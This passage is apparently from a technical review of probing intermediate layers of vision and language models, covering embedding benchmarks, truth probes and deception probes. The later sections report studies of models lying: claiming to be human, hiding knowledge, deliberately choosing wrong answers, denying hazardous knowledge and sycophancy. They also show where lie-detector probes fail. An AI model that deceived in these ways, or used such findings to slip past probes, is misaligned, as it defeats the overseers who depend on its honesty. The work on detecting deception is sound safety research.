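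Combining layers can help even when no single earlier layer beats the last one. Suppose the last layer and an earlier layer each classify 90 of 100 images correctly, but never misclassify the same image. Switching to the earlier layer would gain nothing, but a head that used the correct layer for each image could classify all 100. Di Salvo and colleagues measured this potential by calculating how often each earlier layer correctly classifies the images that the last layer misclassifies. They then computed the entropy of these correction rates, which is high when many layers correct errors and low when only a few do. The correction rates explained the number of recoverable errors better than disagreement between layers did, since layers can also disagree because the earlier one is wrong.

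Ciernik and colleagues show that the layers contain complementary information about a new task. Because they trained and tested each head on the same dataset, their results do not show whether layer weights learned in one domain will suit another.

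## Language models: reading from the middle layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through its transformer blocks. It then turns the last block's output into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Most current models are autoregressive, so at each position they predict the next token from only the text so far.

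This design gives the last block a narrower role than the middle ones. The output of block 10 at one position feeds block 11 at that position and, through attention, at every later position, so it can help predict words much further on. The last block's output at a position is used only to predict the next token. After "The film was so dull that I left before the", that output has to favour a word such as "end". Training does not reward keeping the writer's opinion easy to read there, although the opinion may be useful in the middle blocks for predicting later sentences. It may still be easy to read in the last block's output, because later blocks don't have to overwrite what the residual stream already carries.

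Multilingual models fit this account. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which correlations across languages rose until about three quarters of the way through the network and then fell, as expected if the last layers must produce a word in one language.

### Middle layers on text-embedding tasks

An embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the output of every layer of several frozen models as embeddings for 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The tasks involve classifying texts, clustering them and ranking them by relevance. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are autoregressive transformers; Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention; and BERT, which fills in missing words from the context on both sides.

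In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 points, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to autoregressive training, but the last layer's specialisation in predicting tokens explains it better. BERT is not autoregressive, yet it also did best below its last layer, which has to predict tokens as the other models' last layers do.

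To find out what the middle layers do differently, they measured how much each layer compresses text. They took the inner products between a set of feature vectors, computed the eigenvalues λ_i of the resulting matrix, and calculated the entropy

S = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i = λ_i / Σ_k λ_k.

Four equal eigenvalues give an entropy of 1.39, which corresponds to features spread evenly over four directions. If one eigenvalue makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, the entropy is 0.17, which corresponds to about 1.2 directions. "Prompt entropy" applies this formula to the tokens of one text.

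They also measured curvature, the average angle between successive steps from one token's features to the next. They used three other measures (InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME) to test invariance by altering each text twice, for example by swapping characters, and checking whether the two versions stayed closer to each other than to other texts.

In Pythia, prompt entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and the dip deepened during training and was larger in bigger models. Skean and colleagues conclude that the middle layers discard noise while keeping the information tasks require. All their measures were related to task performance across the layers of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, most strongly DiME, curvature and InfoNCE.

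The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. The correlation measure runs from 0 to 1 and has no sign, so it does not show whether more compression goes with better or worse performance. BERT's entropy stayed high and Mamba's changed little, yet both also did better at intermediate layers, so the gain doesn't require a sharp dip in entropy. LiDAR scores, which rise with invariance, were lowest in Pythia's middle layers. However, an earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found that lower entropy in Llama 3's middle layers went with higher accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.43).

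With low prompt entropy, the tokens within each text can become more alike while the texts stay distinct, whereas the neural collapse described earlier merges different inputs. This difference may be why compressed middle layers can still transfer well. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites evidence that the first layers to transfer well are near the peak of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe how the features vary.

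### Reading the normalised features at 60% depth

In their module-by-module study, Odonnat and colleagues also probed nine language models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They averaged each module's output over the tokens of a text and fitted linear probes for 24 MTEB classification tasks in 31 languages. They trained each probe on only 8 to 16 examples per class and repeated the fitting ten times.

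The best depth was about 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. In eight of the nine models, the best module was LN2, the normalised input to a block's feedforward network. They therefore propose a fixed rule, LN2@60, which reads LN2 at 60% depth. The table gives gains in percentage points over the last block's residual stream:

| Family | Weights | Residual stream at 60% | LN2@60 | Best location |
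|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | +0.6, +0.1, +0.7 | +2.1, +2.9, +3.5 | 2.5, 3.6, 4.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B | −1.1, +0.8, +1.3 | +2.0, +2.2, +2.4 | 2.0, 2.4, 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B | +0.2, +0.8, +1.0 | +2.0, +2.3, +2.6 | 2.6, 3.0, 2.8 |

LN2@60 gained 2.4 points on average over the usual features, but the residual stream at the same depth gained only 0.5. Most of the rule's benefit therefore depends on the choice of module as well as depth. With LN2@60, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 64.2%, almost the same as EmbeddingGemma (64.4%), a model developed from Gemma 3 to produce embeddings.

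Normalisation may help because it gives every token's features a similar size, so no token dominates the average. It may also make the probe easier to fit. In the vision experiments, Odonnat and colleagues standardised all features before fitting the probes, and LN2 was rarely the best module. The language benchmark's protocol does not standardise features, and it fits a penalised classifier for at most 100 iterations. Standardising the residual stream in the same way would show how much of LN2's advantage comes from scale.

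The effect of depth varied with the kind of task. Averaging the published results by type shows that moving to 60% depth in the residual stream raised accuracy on all eight sentiment tasks, by an average of 3.8 points, but lowered it by an average of 1.2 points on the ten tasks about news categories or topics. LN2@60 gained 5.3 points on the sentiment tasks and 1.3 on the others. A text's topic strongly affects which words come next, so the last layer may retain it more readily than the writer's attitude. Without the two largest gains, on Polish and Bulgarian reviews, the overall average gain would fall to 1.8 points. As with the rule for vision models, the researchers chose 60% after seeing the results on these same models and tasks.

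These benchmarks test transfer to new tasks by training probes on labelled examples of each task. They do not test a single task under a controlled shift, so they can't show whether a probe trained on one kind of text will work on another.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar statements

Research on truthfulness comes closer to that test. A truth probe uses a model's internal features to predict whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether the model is lying. The probes below are source-trained, and the shift may be a new sentence form, a new subject or a different kind of lie. Scores are AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe reverses true and false.

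Accuracy on the training dataset tends to peak in the middle layers, as *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found across several models. But the layer that does best there is not reliably the best on other datasets.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) provide the clearest layer-by-layer evidence in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained linear probes at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, and only probes from the middle layers transferred well.

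A feature that records whether the city and country belong together would produce this reversal:

| Statement | City and country match | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |

The match is a spurious correlation because it predicts truth perfectly in the training data but predicts the opposite under negation. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along a stable direction. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and in the middle layers the stable direction had the larger share. The early layers fail here because the model has not yet computed a general truth feature, whereas in the tunnel effect the late layers lose information.

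Validation data from the training set cannot be used to detect the problem, because probes at layer 4 and in the middle layers both score almost perfectly on it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with Llama 3.3 70B. Their rule was to use the earliest layer with the highest validation score. This rule selected a middle layer for most of the probes, but it would have selected layers 4 and 5 for two of them. For those two, they used a separate dataset of deceptive role-play to choose layers 22 and 36 instead. One of the two probes was trained on the same facts paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest. The label can be read from the instruction alone, so even a very early layer can separate the two classes.

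The best depth also varies by subject. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements became linearly readable at later layers than the truth of simple facts. Even at a fairly late layer, the probes often failed on harder tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the layer contained information that the first probe did not use.

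### Checking a model's own answers

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on three models with 2 to 3 billion weights to detect the models' own wrong answers. They trained the probes only on TriviaQA and used held-out questions from it to choose the layer. They then tested the same layer on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects.

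An ordinary correctness probe can exploit features such as answer length. To prevent this, they added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. With equal numbers of all four combinations, neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label alone. The table shows AUROC for small nonlinear probes of both kinds:

| Model | Probe | Chosen layer | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
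|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 13 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | With added word | 14 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 12 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| | With added word | 14 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Ordinary | 10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | With added word | 20 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The new labels improved transfer in five of six cases, though they lowered accuracy on TriviaQA in two models. The layers chosen for the new probes were near the middle, and all the probes transferred better than chance. These scores do not show how much better another layer would have done.

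In Qwen, the score on the training dataset was a poor guide to transfer. A linear probe at layer 11 scored 0.54 on TriviaQA validation data but 0.67 on PopQA, while the nonlinear probe at layer 20 scored 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.57 on PopQA. The two probes differ in type as well as layer, and PopQA mislabels requests for clarification as wrong answers.

The new labels also make the task harder for a linear probe. Each label depends on a combination of two bits, whether the answer is correct and which word follows it, much like the earlier two-bit product that no linear classifier could predict. A linear probe therefore works only if the model has already combined the two bits. A nonlinear probe can combine them itself, but it can also combine the added word with answer length, so the balancing may not remove that shortcut, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge.

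Another of their experiments suggests how compression could harm transfer without hurting performance much on the training dataset. When they restricted Gemma's probe to the 64 directions that accounted for most of the TriviaQA features, it kept 85% of its above-chance score on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, it still kept 72% on TriviaQA but was no longer significantly better than chance on PopQA.

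### Different lies, different depths

Deception probes show the same dependence on the test data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples of honest and deceptive replies and tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights. They compared probes at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. The target-trained probes in the table read the features after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive, so the two kinds of probe are not exactly comparable.

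| Kind of lie | Source-trained, 20% | Source-trained, 66% | Target-trained, 20% | Target-trained, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

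Source-trained probes did better at the deeper layer on the first two kinds of lie and much worse on the third. On the fourth, they gave a nearly complete reversal at both depths. Target-trained probes did at least as well at the deeper layer on all four, so the source-trained probes' failures at that layer do not mean that the model had lost the information. With only two depths and no significance tests, the study cannot show which layer is best for any of these lies.

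Changing the layer may not be enough to make a probe generalise if it has learned the wrong distinction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred poorly between tasks at the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, and reported similar results for other layers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer.

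Better training data can correct some of these errors. Von Klinski and colleagues compared a probe trained on plain true and false statements with one whose training data also included a third topic and questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. On examples where only the false answer follows the formatting instructions, the original probe scored 0.105, so it mostly tracked obedience, and the new one scored 1.000. The score also rose from 0.885 to 0.976 on false claims made while the model played characters such as a flat-earther, in a test where true and false answers came after the same instructions. They designed the new data to remove the confusion with obedience, so the first result was expected. The second result is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

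Reading several layers together is another way to avoid choosing one. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a probe that reads all layers transfers better to new subjects than probes on the last layer or on the layer most accurate in training. The benefit may be small when the test data resemble the training data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the best layer was 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen, but neighbouring layers did nearly as well, and averaging predictions from several layers raised AUROC by less than 0.01.

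*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the features themselves are often adequate. In Llama 3.3 70B, linear probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five, and a probe trained on another kind of lie scored about 0.28 on them. But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, so the features can support a probe that works for all of them, even though training on one dataset does not always produce it.
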